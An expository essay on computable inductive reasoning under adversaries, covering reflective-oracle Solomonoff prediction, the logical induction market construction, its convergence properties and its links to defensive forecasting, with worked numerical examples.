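No one appears to have published a computable Bayesian prior that learns general patterns from their instances and is provably untrollable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) continues the study of what computable inductive logics cannot do. The closest recent positive result is about predicting bits. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) asks whether a single Bayesian predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence, such as the rule that every second bit repeats the one before.

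Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before. Kusum cites a construction by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in which an adversary looks at the predictor's forecasts to choose the other bits. The rule always holds, but infinitely often the predictor gives the repeated bit a probability well short of 1. A normalised version of the predictor, whose probabilities for the two possible bits add up to 1, does learn such rules.

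Kusum gives the predictor a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of random programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, so a program can't create a contradiction by asking about itself and doing the opposite. The predictor can then consider a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. This hypothesis can beat the predictor only where the rule applies. As with any hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture, its total advantage is limited by the length of its description, so the predictor must eventually follow the rule too.

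In symbols, let d_n be the distance between the predictor's n-th forecast and the nearest probability that the rule allows. If the rule takes K bits to describe, then for some constant C that is the same for all rules,

2 × (expected sum of all the d_n²) ≤ (K + C) × ln 2

If the rule is 100 bits long and we ignore C, the predictor should be off by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average, no matter how long the sequence is or who chooses the free bits.

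This would cover a version of the prime-printing example. Suppose the sequence encodes questions, each followed by its answer, and infinitely many of the questions have the form "is the k-th number that p prints prime?" If the answer is always yes, the predictor becomes confident of yes, even if an adversary chooses the questions. But the guarantee only covers questions whose answers appear in the sequence, so it excludes undecidable sentences, whose probabilities a troll can keep moving forever. Kusum's predictor also isn't computable, since no program can implement the oracle, though a program can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit. Logical inductors are computable and learn patterns of truth and falsehood, as Garrabrant and colleagues show, but they don't learn by Bayesian updating.

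## Logical induction: probabilities as prices that no efficient trader can exploit

A logical inductor takes its probabilities from a betting market. The probability of a sentence is the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and the prices must not let any reasonably fast trader make unlimited money. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed this standard in 2016 and described a program that meets it. They designed the program to meet only two requirements, that its probabilities can be computed and that nobody can exploit them in practice. They then proved that these two requirements imply ten other properties that philosophers and mathematicians had asked for.

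### Dutch books and omniscience

The standard adapts an old argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treated a person's probabilities as the prices at which she would buy or sell bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that she would accept at those prices but that loses her money whatever happens. Suppose she would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookie can sell her both for $1.10, and she will lose 10 cents because exactly one ticket will pay. If her prices obey the laws of probability, no one can make a Dutch book against her.

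In mathematics this test is too strict. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats the philosopher Ellery Eells's point that a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Someone who has calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can win money from anyone who prices each of the ten possible digits at 10 cents, by buying a ticket on the right one. The bookie is certain to win because the digit could not have been different. The only complete protection is logical omniscience, so Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker test that a limited reasoner could pass.

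### The market and its traders

The market runs in numbered days. A day is just a step in a calculation and can take any amount of real time.

A deductive process is a program that gives the reasoner a finite list of sentences, D_n, on each day n. It may add sentences to the list but never remove them. In the main example of Garrabrant and colleagues, D_n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. But the definition allows sentences to be added in any order that a program can produce, including one chosen by a troll.

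The market is the reasoner's list of prices for each day. A share of a statement φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Its price on day n is P_n(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1 that a program can calculate. The reasoner has to buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at that price.

Many shares never pay out because PA never settles their sentences, so the definition uses worlds to value them. A world is a complete, propositionally consistent assignment of true and false to sentences. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in D_n true. If the process eventually lists every theorem of PA, the only worlds that stay plausible forever are those consistent with PA.

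A trader is a program that places an order each day. Its running time on day n is limited by a fixed polynomial in n, so a trader with a limit of n² steps can run for up to 10,000 steps on day 100. The order is a formula that turns prices into numbers of shares. One trader might compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", buy a number of shares of the cheaper sentence equal to the price difference in dollars, and sell the same number of shares of the more expensive one. This formula doesn't depend on what φ means.

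The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices makes only a tiny change in the order. Traders can build it from past and present prices and rational numbers, using addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and division by numbers no smaller than 1.

Let q_i(φ) be the number of shares of φ that the trader buys on day i, with a negative number for sales, and let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in world W and 0 if it is false. The trader's net worth in W after n days is

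the sum, over all days i up to n and all sentences φ, of q_i(φ) × (W(φ) − P_i(φ))

The trader exploits the market if, across every day n and every world plausible on that day, its net worth never falls below some fixed amount but can exceed any amount.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share each day. If the deductive process lists the sentence on day 40, the trader has risked at most $19.50 before then. From day 40 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so every share, whether bought before or after that day, is worth 50 cents more than the trader paid. After 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead in every plausible world, and its gains keep growing without limit.

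The lower limit on net worth excludes traders who raise their stakes without end. A trader who buys 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 may come out ahead each time, but it doesn't count as exploiting the market if its possible losses keep growing.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it relative to that process. A market that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor.

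The criterion is more lenient than the ban on Dutch books because it considers only efficient traders and allows them to win any finite amount. It is also stricter in one respect, because a trader's gains only have to be possible, while a Dutch book's must be certain. Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence falls towards 0, and a trader spends a dollar in total on more and more shares of it. The shares may never pay out, but the sentence always remains true in some plausible worlds, so the trader's possible gains have no limit and the criterion forbids such prices.

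### A trader who knows that two sentences exclude each other

Let A be "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7" and let B be "the 10^100th digit of π is an 8". They can't both be true. If their prices add up to more than $1, a trader can sell a share of each, collect more than $1, and pay out at most $1.

A trader can sell a + b − 1 shares of each sentence when that number is positive, where a and b are the prices of A and B. Selling one full share of each whenever a + b exceeds $1 isn't allowed, because the order would jump from nothing to a full share as the total passed $1.

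Suppose the reasoner prices A at 60 cents and B at 70 cents every day, and the deductive process lists "A and B are not both true" on day 11. Each day, the trader sells 0.3 of a share of each sentence, collects 0.3 × $1.30 = $0.39, and owes 30 cents for each sentence that is true.

| World | One day's result | Net worth after 10 days | Net worth after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is true | +$0.09 | +$0.90 | +$9.00 |
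| Only B is true | +$0.09 | +$0.90 | +$9.00 |
| Neither is true | +$0.39 | +$3.90 | +$39.00 |
| Both are true | −$0.21 | −$2.10 | no longer plausible |

The trader's net worth never falls below −$2.10 in any world that is plausible at the time, and it grows without limit in the three kinds of world that remain. So the trader exploits this market without predicting the digit. The table would look the same if A and B were undecidable sentences that PA proved to be incompatible.

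Prices can stay slightly wrong forever without this trader exploiting the market. Once the process has listed the exclusion, the trader gains (a + b − 1)² each day in its worst plausible world. If the prices add up to $1 + 1/n on day n, these gains total less than $1.65, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.645. But another permitted trader sells one full share of each sentence every day, whatever the prices. In its worst plausible world, its gains total 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. So prices that always add up to slightly more than $1 satisfy the criterion only if the daily excesses have a finite total.

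Traders can also use a rule that produces a new pair of incompatible sentences every day. The proofs that the pairs are incompatible may take longer and longer to appear. A trader who sold every overpriced pair at once could have thousands of unsettled sales, with no limit on its possible losses. The trader therefore sells one pair, waits until no plausible world makes both sentences true, and then looks for the next overpriced pair. Using strategies like this, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor eventually prices each new pair sensibly on the day it comes up, even if the proof is still far off.

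### Finding prices that a trader can't beat

The 2016 algorithm constructs a logical inductor for any deductive process. It has three parts: a market maker that sets the prices, a budgeter that limits each trader's losses, and a firm that combines all the traders into one.

The market maker handles a single trader. Each day it receives the trader's order formula and looks for prices at which the order can't make a profit. To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting prices:

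new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ the trader would buy at the old prices

The rule replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. It raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, although adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense. In the example, the trader would sell 0.3 of a share of each sentence at 60 and 70 cents, so the rule lowers the prices to 30 and 40 cents. The trader would make no trades at these prices, so the rule doesn't change them further.

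Prices that the rule leaves unchanged are a fixed point. Repeating the rule doesn't always lead to one, but a fixed point always exists. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, however many dimensions the cube has. Here the cube has one dimension for each sentence in the order, and each price runs from 0 to 1.

At a fixed point the trader can't profit in any world. If it buys a sentence there, the price must already be $1, since the rule would otherwise raise it, and the ticket pays at most $1. If it sells a sentence, the price must already be $0, so it collects nothing and may have to pay. At any price in between, it does not trade.

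The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which the market maker can't write down. So on day n it searches through all lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the day's order earns at most 1/2^n dollars in every world. Continuity guarantees that such a list exists close to the fixed point. The market maker can test each list because the order involves only finitely many sentences, which can be made true or false in only finitely many ways. The trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, so its total gain never reaches $1.

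### Why orders must be continuous

The fixed-point theorem doesn't apply to discontinuous functions. For example, the market maker has no safe price to offer a trader that buys one share of φ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. At any price below 50 cents, the trader gains more than 50 cents in the worlds where φ is true, and at 50 cents or above, it gains at least 50 cents in the worlds where φ is false.

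Now suppose the trader's order changes gradually with the price. The trader buys one share at 40 cents or below and sells one share at 60 cents or above. Between those prices, its order changes steadily, passing through zero at 50 cents, so the market maker can set the price at 50 cents and the trader will not trade. The trader may make this change as steep as it likes, and steeper every day, as long as the order never jumps. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this restriction to letting the trader see prices only to a limited precision.

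Any market in which traders can bet on the prices themselves needs some restriction like this. PA can express a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If the trader that switches from buying to selling at 50 cents could bet on such sentences, it would be right every time, whatever prices the reasoner chose.

### Combining all the traders

The market maker can keep one trader's gains below $1, but the criterion covers infinitely many traders. The construction therefore merges them all into a single trader, the firm, which exploits the market if any member does.

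Simply adding up their orders would not work, because one trader's endless losses could cancel another's gains. The budgeter prevents this. It gives a trader a budget of b dollars and checks each order against every plausible world. The amount the trader has left in a world is b plus its net worth there. If an order could lose more than that in some plausible world, the budgeter reduces the whole order by the factor

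amount left in that world / amount the order could lose in that world

using the smallest such factor if there are several. If the trader's original orders would have used up the whole budget in some plausible world, the budgeter cancels everything it tries to do from the next day on. A trader whose possible losses always stay below b dollars can trade exactly as it wishes. Since a trader's past gains count towards what it has left, a successful trader can also place larger orders.

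The firm then needs a list of all polynomial-time traders. No program can tell in general whether another program always runs in polynomial time, so the firm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial instead. Each day, it runs each program for the number of steps that the paired polynomial allows and ignores any program that hasn't produced a valid order by then. This list includes every polynomial-time trader.

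Trader number k joins the firm on day k. The firm includes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with a budget of $2, and so on, and it multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 1/2^(k+b). A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so the firm can lose at most the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all k and b, which is $2. Although there are infinitely many copies, a program can calculate the firm's combined order on day n, because only n traders have joined by then and increasing their budgets beyond a certain size doesn't change their orders.

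Each day, the firm works out its order formula, and the market maker sets prices at which that order can gain almost nothing. These prices are the algorithm's probabilities.

To see that they meet the criterion, suppose some polynomial-time trader exploited them. This trader is on the firm's list, as number k. Its possible losses have a limit, so some budget b is large enough never to restrict it. The firm receives 1/2^(k+b) of the gains of the copy with that budget, and all the other copies together can cost the firm at most $2. The copy's gains have no limit, so the firm's gains would have no limit either. But the market maker keeps the firm's gains below $1, so no such trader exists.

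### How the prices improve

Two traders are enough to show how this procedure corrects a mistake. One is the seller from the earlier example, who sells a + b − 1 shares each of A and B when that number is positive. The other is a buyer who thinks both sentences are likely and buys 0.8 − a shares of A and 0.8 − b shares of B. We assume the deductive process has already listed the fact that A and B aren't both true, and we ignore the firm's weights and the market maker's rounding.

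On the first day, the market maker prices both sentences at 60 cents. The buyer orders 0.2 of a share of each and the seller offers the same amount, so their orders cancel. The buyer pays 24 cents and can get back at most 20, since at most one of the sentences is true. In worlds where neither is true, it loses all 24 cents.

If the buyer has a budget of $1, it has only 4 cents left in those worlds after four days. On the fifth day the budgeter reduces the buyer's order so that the buyer can't lose more than that. The seller meets less demand, and the prices drop to about 52 cents each. From the sixth day on, the budgeter keeps the buyer out of the market, and the prices add up to at most $1.

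The seller used only the fact that the sentences are incompatible and made no prediction about either of them. Like one of Kosoy's incomplete models, a trader can make predictions about some things and not others. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as one of the main differences between their method and earlier ways of combining experts.

The algorithm starts with no information about numbers. The deductive process in effect supplies only facts such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true" and "sentence 8,517 is false". Any further information about arithmetic has to come from traders whose rules have worked so far.

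### Large losses and late guarantees

The proof allows individual traders to win a lot. The firm's gains are below $1 and the other copies can cost it at most $2, so trader k with budget b can win up to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. The seller in the table risked up to $2.10, so a budget of $3 would never restrict it. If it were number 20 on the list, it could win up to 3 × 2^23, or about $25 million. Its net worth grows by at most 39 cents a day, in the worlds where neither sentence is true, so the proof allows the reasoner to price A at 60 cents and B at 70 cents for about 65 million days. With the same budget, the hundredth trader on the list could win up to about 3 × 10^31 dollars.

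Other traders may correct the mistake much sooner, and a different list might put the seller first. But every list has to put some traders late, and the limit doubles with each place down the list.

The criterion itself doesn't guarantee even this much, because it constrains prices only in the long run and not on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days never affects whether a market is a logical inductor. In their example, a logical inductor remains one after someone sets its prices for every sentence to 0 on day 23. A market whose prices are all 0 for the first billion days is also a logical inductor, provided that its prices are good enough afterwards.

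The algorithm's early prices can be strange even without such interference. The market maker gives a positive price only to sentences that appear in the firm's order that day, so if no trader has yet traded a sentence S or its negation, the algorithm prices both at 0. Eisenstat's prior never prices both at 0, because it is propositionally coherent from the start.

### Running time and speed of convergence

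Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for their algorithm, but they describe the running time as "abysmal" and don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They say the running time depends heavily on the order in which the program lists the traders and searches through the fractions. They also say they chose their definitions to make the theory clear rather than the program fast.

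The search for prices alone would make the algorithm hopeless to run. If an order mentioned twenty sentences, there would be about 10^40 ways to price them in whole cents, and by day 20 the prices must keep the order from earning more than about a millionth of a dollar. The deductive process can also be very slow. If proofs use an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^17 strings of ten symbols to check on day 10.

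A cleverer program might avoid much of this work, but no logical inductor for PA can be as fast as its traders. If a polynomial-time program could calculate the prices, a trader could run it too. The trader could then bet on a sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents. It would calculate the price, then buy one share if the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. The order would be for a fixed amount, with no formula that could jump, so the continuity rule would not restrict it. The trader would gain at least 50 cents on each bet. By waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, it would keep its possible losses small and exploit the market.

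Garrabrant and colleagues note that the limit to polynomial time isn't crucial to the definition, and the same construction works with a smaller class of traders, such as those that run in linear time. The resulting market would be faster to compute but would learn fewer patterns. The 2016 paper suggests trying this in a narrow area of reasoning, with ordinary approximation methods instead of the exhaustive search, and leaves open how well it would work.

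The user also can't choose where the algorithm spends its computation. Someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can't make it concentrate on related sentences, because it processes every trader's order, whatever the order is about.

Prices that take less time to calculate presumably take more days to settle. Garrabrant and colleagues leave this trade-off as an open problem, but they prove one limit that applies to every logical inductor for PA. The price of each theorem approaches $1, but as with Eisenstat's prior, no program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day by which the price is sure to have settled within that margin of $1.

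With such a program, we could decide whether any given sentence φ is a theorem. We would look for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a day when φ's price was further from $1 than the program allows for a theorem. Exactly one of these searches would succeed, since the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below $1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA.

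## When the adversary chooses the questions a logical inductor must answer

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for each sentence converges, whatever order the deductive process lists the theorems in. An adversary therefore can't keep a price oscillating forever, but it can still look for sentences whose prices are wrong. Suppose that on each day n it names one sentence, φ_n, and looks up that day's price, P_n(φ_n).

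The adversary's questions give the inductor no information. The inductor assigns a probability to every sentence every day, whether or not anyone asks, so the adversary can choose which probabilities to look at but can't change them by asking. This differs from the Bayesian case, where a troll moves the reasoner's probability by stating theorems.

The adversary will certainly find errors. If the inductor prices "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7" at 10 cents, the price is off by either 10 or 90 cents. But the adversary can profit from an error only if it knows whether the price is too high or too low, and that depends mainly on its computing power.

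### Questions that a fast program can write

Let the adversary be a polynomial-time program that takes the day number n and writes down φ_n. The program doesn't have to determine whether φ_n is true. If every φ_n is provable, the inductor's probability P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 as n grows, and if every φ_n is disprovable, it approaches 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction.

The program p from the earlier example prints one large number after another, all of them prime. On day n the adversary asks whether the n-th number is prime, which it can do without running p. PA can prove each answer by working through the computation, even if it has no proof that p prints only primes. Eisenstat's reasoner never gave the next instance a probability of more than about 3/4, however many successes it had seen. The logical inductor's price for the n-th instance on day n approaches $1,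 even if p is so slow that the deductive process doesn't list the answer until day 2^n.

The proof uses a trader that buys one share of the day's sentence when it costs less than 90 cents, then waits until the deductive process has settled that sentence before buying another. Just above 90 cents, its order shrinks gradually to zero so that it varies continuously with the price. The trader never has more than a dollar at risk and gains at least 10 cents on each full share. If the price fell below 90 cents infinitely often, its gains would grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learns to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

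The theorem sets no limit on how long this learning takes. If this trader is number 20 on the 2016 algorithm's list and has a budget of $1, the proof that the algorithm works allows it to win up to 3 × 2^21 dollars, or about 63 million purchases at 10 cents each. If answers arrive on day 2^n, the trader can make its first purchase on day 20, its second on about day one million, and its third on a day whose number has more than 300,000 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose such traders to make the proofs easy and that a cleverer one could profit faster.

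The adversary can also ask about programs that never halt. Let q be such a program, and suppose PA can't prove that q never halts. PA can still refute "q halts within 10^n steps" for each n, so the price of that sentence on day n approaches 0. The same is true with any computable function in place of 10^n. But "q halts", with no time limit, is undecidable, and its price converges to something above 0. An adversary who knows that q runs forever could call this price an error but couldn't exploit it by selling shares, because worlds in which q halts always remain plausible, and the adversary's possible losses in those worlds would grow with every sale.

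### Lists that mix true and false sentences

Most lists contain both theorems and anti-theorems. Suppose PA settles every sentence on the list, and let t_i be 1 if φ_i is a theorem and 0 if it is an anti-theorem. The average bias after n days is

[w_1 × (P_1(φ_1) − t_1) + … + w_n × (P_n(φ_n) − t_n)] / (w_1 + … + w_n)

The weights w_i, each between 0 and 1, determine how much each day counts. A polynomial-time program must supply each weight as a continuous formula in the prices, just as a trader supplies its orders, and the weights must sum to infinity. Someone might count every day equally, or count only the days when the price is between 79 and 81 cents, with a smooth cutoff at each end.

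Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and that if it converges, it converges to 0. They call this recurring unbiasedness. This means that if the fraction of true sentences converges for the days when the price is between 79 and 81 cents, the limit is between 79% and 81%.

When every day counts equally, the bias has to keep returning to 0. Each new day can change the average less than the day before, so eventually the average can't cross 0 without coming close to it. If the bias stopped returning to 0, it would therefore have to stay on one side, say below −0.1. Prices would then be at least 10 cents too low on average over every long initial stretch of the list. A trader could buy a tiny amount each day, reducing the amount so slowly that early days hardly mattered, and never buy more than one share in total. These purchases would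 be equivalent to a combination of equal daily purchases over initial stretches of different lengths, so the trader would gain close to 10 cents. Once nearly all the sentences were settled, it could start again, and its gains would have no limit.

This argument needs the prices to be too low over every long initial stretch. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example without this steady error. The list of sentences is divided into consecutive clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster make the same claim, that a particular digit of π is even. The Ackermann function gives the digit's position, and it grows so fast that nobody could compute more than the first few of these digits. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should price every sentence at 50 cents.

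At the end of each cluster, that cluster makes up about 90% of the list so far. If its sentences are true, at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true, and the average bias is −0.4 or lower. If the next cluster is false, the average bias at its end is 0.4 or higher. The average passes through 0 in between, which is all that recurring unbiasedness requires. We therefore can't use the theorem to distinguish this reasoner, whose prices are sensible, from one whose prices really are too high or too low for long periods.

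Traders can't correct the errors in such periods when the answers arrive late. Suppose a trader suspects that a cluster of a billion sentences is underpriced at 50 cents a share. Buying one share of each before any answer arrives puts $500 million at risk, and the next cluster is ten times as large. The criterion doesn't rule out errors that only a trader with unlimited possible losses could correct.

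### What prompt answers add

Garrabrant and colleagues get a stronger result, called unbiasedness from feedback, by averaging the bias over fewer days. If a program can work out the answer to each question included in the average by the time the next one comes up, the average bias converges to 0.

For example, suppose the question on day n is whether the 2^n-th digit of π is even. Known methods take somewhat more than 2^n steps to answer this, but fewer than 4^n when n is large. So if we count only days 4, 4^4 = 256, 4^256, and so on, the average bias over these days converges to 0. The number 4^256 has 155 digits.

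For hard questions, the gaps have to grow faster than any polynomial. If a polynomial-time program could answer each question on the day it came up, it could write down whichever of φ_n and "not φ_n" was a theorem. By provability induction, the inductor would then learn to answer these questions correctly.

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) analyses a bet that shows why prompt answers help. A gambler who knows how each bet turned out before making the next can always stake the same fraction of her current wealth. Suppose she starts with $1, and each share costs 50 cents and pays $1 if its sentence is true. If she always buys a tenth as many shares as she has dollars, each true sentence multiplies her wealth by 1.05 and each false one by 0.95. If 600 out of 1,000 sentences are true, she ends up with more than $6,000, whatever order the true and false ones come in.

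A long run of false sentences could wipe out most of her gains, but she can never lose more than her original dollar. If the bias kept returning to −0.1 over longer and longer periods, her wealth would reach higher and higher peaks, which is enough to exploit the market. A logical inductor therefore has to prevent such swings when traders can learn the answers quickly enough. When they can't, a trader doesn't know its current wealth and can't safely stake a fraction of it.

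### Questions that look random

A further theorem covers sentences whose truth is unpredictable. A list of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted fraction of true sentences converges to p for every choice of weights of the kind described above. No efficient rule, even one that uses the prices, can then pick out sentences that are true more often than the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price P_n(φ_n) of sentences in such a list approaches p.

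Suppose the question on day n is whether the 2^n-th digit of π is a 7. If these digits are pseudorandom in this sense, which nobody has proved, the price on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. If the price kept falling below 8 cents, a trader could buy shares at those times, holding at most one unsettled share in total. About a tenth of its shares would pay a dollar, so it would gain at least 2 cents a share on average.

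The clusters aren't pseudorandom by this definition, because the fraction of true sentences swings forever. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a version that uses only weights spread out over time. They choose a function f and require the total weight between day n and day f(n) to stay below some fixed number. If f grows fast enough, no cluster can contribute much weight before its answer is available. Assuming the digits are hard to predict, the price of each sentence in the clusters then approaches 50 cents. So the inductor's average bias is large at the end of almost every cluster, even though no efficient method could set better prices.

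The adversary might instead ask about groups of related sentences, such as groups of seven in which exactly three are true. The inductor may not be able to tell which three, but its prices for the seven will eventually add up to about $3. A trader can correct a wrong total without knowing anything about the individual sentences, as in the earlier example of two incompatible digits.

A polynomial-time adversary can therefore make the inductor's record look bad for long periods. But if its orders are continuous, it can't win unlimited amounts from the errors while keeping its possible losses limited, because it would then be a trader that exploits the market.

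### Questions about the inductor's own prices

A fast program can also write questions about prices that it could never compute. Let χ_n be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below p". When p = 1/2, this is the sentence used earlier to show why traders' orders must be continuous. A method due to Gödel lets a sentence refer to itself in this way. Writing χ_n requires only the text of the pricing program, not its output.

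Suppose p is 80 cents. If the price of χ_n on day n is 70 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, but if the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing. Every price is wrong, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of χ_n approaches 80 cents as n grows.

To see why, consider a trader that buys one share at 78 cents or below, part of a share between 78 and 79 cents, and nothing at 79 cents or above. It buys only when the price is below 80 cents, so χ_n is true and every share eventually pays $1, a gain of at least 21 cents per share. If the price fell to 78 cents infinitely often, the trader could exploit the market by waiting for each purchase to settle before buying again. Another trader can start selling just above 81 cents. It sells only when χ_n is false, so it never has to pay out. The same argument works for any distance from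 80 cents, so the price has to approach 80 cents.

To profit from the remaining error, a trader would have to jump from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, which the continuity rule forbids. It can make the switch more abrupt every day, but the price can also move closer to 80 cents.

Each χ_n is still either true or false, so the price is always off by about 20 or 80 cents. By recurring unbiasedness, the fraction of these sentences that are true repeatedly returns to about 80%. The price is usually a tiny amount below 80 cents and sometimes at or above it, and no efficient trader can find an exploitable pattern in this. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a brain scanner who asks how confident you are that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you became sure either way, you would have a reason to change your mind.

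Most questions about today's prices are easier. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture costs 65 cents today. Once the inductor has learned how such questions work, it prices the sentence "today's price of Goldbach's conjecture is between 60 and 70 cents" at close to $1. It can remain unsure only when the conjecture's price is very close to 60 or 70 cents, and this margin shrinks towards 0 over time.

### Forecasting when the opponent sees the forecast

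Statisticians had met the same difficulty in forecasting ordinary events. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days when she says the chance of rain is 30%. In 1985 David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic method of forecasting is well calibrated on every possible sequence of events.

In Dawid's construction, as Vovk and colleagues describe it, an opponent sees each forecast, then makes it rain if the forecast was below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. This is χ_n with p equal to 1/2, except that for χ_n the pricing program itself, rather than an opponent, determines the answer.

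Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can stay calibrated against an opponent who controls the weather if she chooses her forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know her method but must choose the weather before she draws the forecast. If she tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, the opponent can't make it rain only when the forecast is 49%. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) notes that their result concerned the long run, that later work gave versions for a limited number of forecasts, and that some calibration results need very little randomness.

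Vovk and colleagues keep the forecasts deterministic and restrict the tests instead. In their game, a gambler called Skeptic tries to show that the forecasts are bad by betting against them. Before each forecast, Skeptic announces a continuous function S(p), the number of shares he will buy if the forecast is p, with negative numbers for sales. The forecaster then chooses p as follows:

- If S(p) is 0 for some p, she chooses that p, and Skeptic makes no bet.
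- If S(p) is always positive, she chooses 1. Skeptic pays a dollar for each share and can't get back more.
- If S(p) is always negative, she chooses 0. Skeptic sells his shares for nothing.

A continuous function that takes both positive and negative values must be 0 somewhere in between, so one of the three cases always applies, and Skeptic never gains, whatever the opponent does. This is the market maker's method for a single yes-or-no question. Against Dawid's opponent, the forecasts approach 50%, and neither a continuous test nor an observer with limited precision can detect that they are always on the wrong side. To pass tests that distinguish sharply between forecasts just below 50% and forecasts of exactly 50%, the forecaster would again need to randomize.

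*Predictions as statements and decisions* extends the result to outcomes other than yes and no, and credits the general idea to a lemma by Leonid Levin. The method also resembles logical induction in how it combines advice. In *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007), an expert's advice can depend continuously on the forecast, as a trader's order in logical induction depends on the price.

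The weather opponent can choose the outcome after seeing the forecast, which gives it an advantage over a logical inductor's questioner, who can't change what PA proves. But the weather forecaster learns each outcome before making her next forecast, while a logical inductor may have to assign probabilities to billions of sentences before it learns whether the first was true.

### Bounds for a limited number of questions

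When answers arrive promptly, forecasters can have guarantees that apply after a known number of questions. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys methods whose average error on a chosen test is at most M/√T after T forecasts, where M depends on the test. This bound holds even if the opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. If M is 1, the error is at most 0.01 after 10,000 forecasts.

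The simplest test for bias compares the average forecast with the fraction of events that happened. If a forecaster predicts 0 on the first day and then repeats the previous day's outcome, the two averages differ by at most 1/T after T days. But if the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0, her forecasts are completely wrong every day after the first. Low average bias therefore shows little unless it also holds for other ways of weighting the days. Recurring unbiasedness covers all efficient continuous weightings, including one that counts only even days.

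Perdomo and Recht's more general method uses a list of continuous tests, each of which can depend on the forecast and other information available that day. It keeps a running total of past errors, from which it calculates a function S(p) like Skeptic's. If S(p) changes sign, the method finds a zero by repeatedly halving the range of possible forecasts. Each forecast takes time roughly proportional to the number of tests, so the method is practical, unlike the logical induction algorithm's search through all lists of fractions.

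The method can also handle answers that arrive late, as long as the delay has a known limit. Suppose each answer arrives within D days. We can run D copies of the forecaster and give each copy every D-th question, so that each copy receives the answer to its last question before it gets the next. Each copy's total error is at most M√(T/D), so the average error over all T questions is at most M√(D/T). With M equal to 1, 10,000 questions and a delay of 100 days, this bound is 0.1, compared with 0.01 without the delay. If the delay is as long as the whole series of questions, the bound is no better than M. This helps explain the large gap between recurring unbiasedness and unbiasedness from feedback.

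No such bound can hold for every logical inductor, because a market can set every price to 0 for the first billion days and still be a logical inductor. A bound would have to be proved for a particular algorithm. It would also have to cover delays that grow without limit and infinitely many traders, whereas Perdomo and Recht's bounds are for a chosen set of tests.

### An adversary with more computing power

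An adversary with enough computing power can find a statement every day that the inductor prices badly, and know whether the price is too high or too low. The following derivation uses only the recursive inseparability of theorems and anti-theorems and the fact that a program can calculate the inductor's prices.

Choose any day n, and suppose that every theorem of PA had a price above 1/2 that day and every anti-theorem had a price of at most 1/2. A program could then separate theorems from anti-theorems by calculating their prices, which inseparability rules out. So each day, either some theorem has a price of at most 1/2 or some anti-theorem has a price above 1/2. (Prices are exact fractions, so the argument doesn't need the usual margin for approximation.)

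A slow program can find such a sentence. It lists the theorems and anti-theorems of PA, calculates the day's price for each one, and stops when it finds a theorem priced at 50 cents or less or an anti-theorem priced at 50 cents or more. It may take far longer than the inductor took to set the prices, but it always finishes. That price is off by at least 50 cents. The argument can't guarantee a larger error in general, since a market that priced everything at 50 cents would never be off by more.

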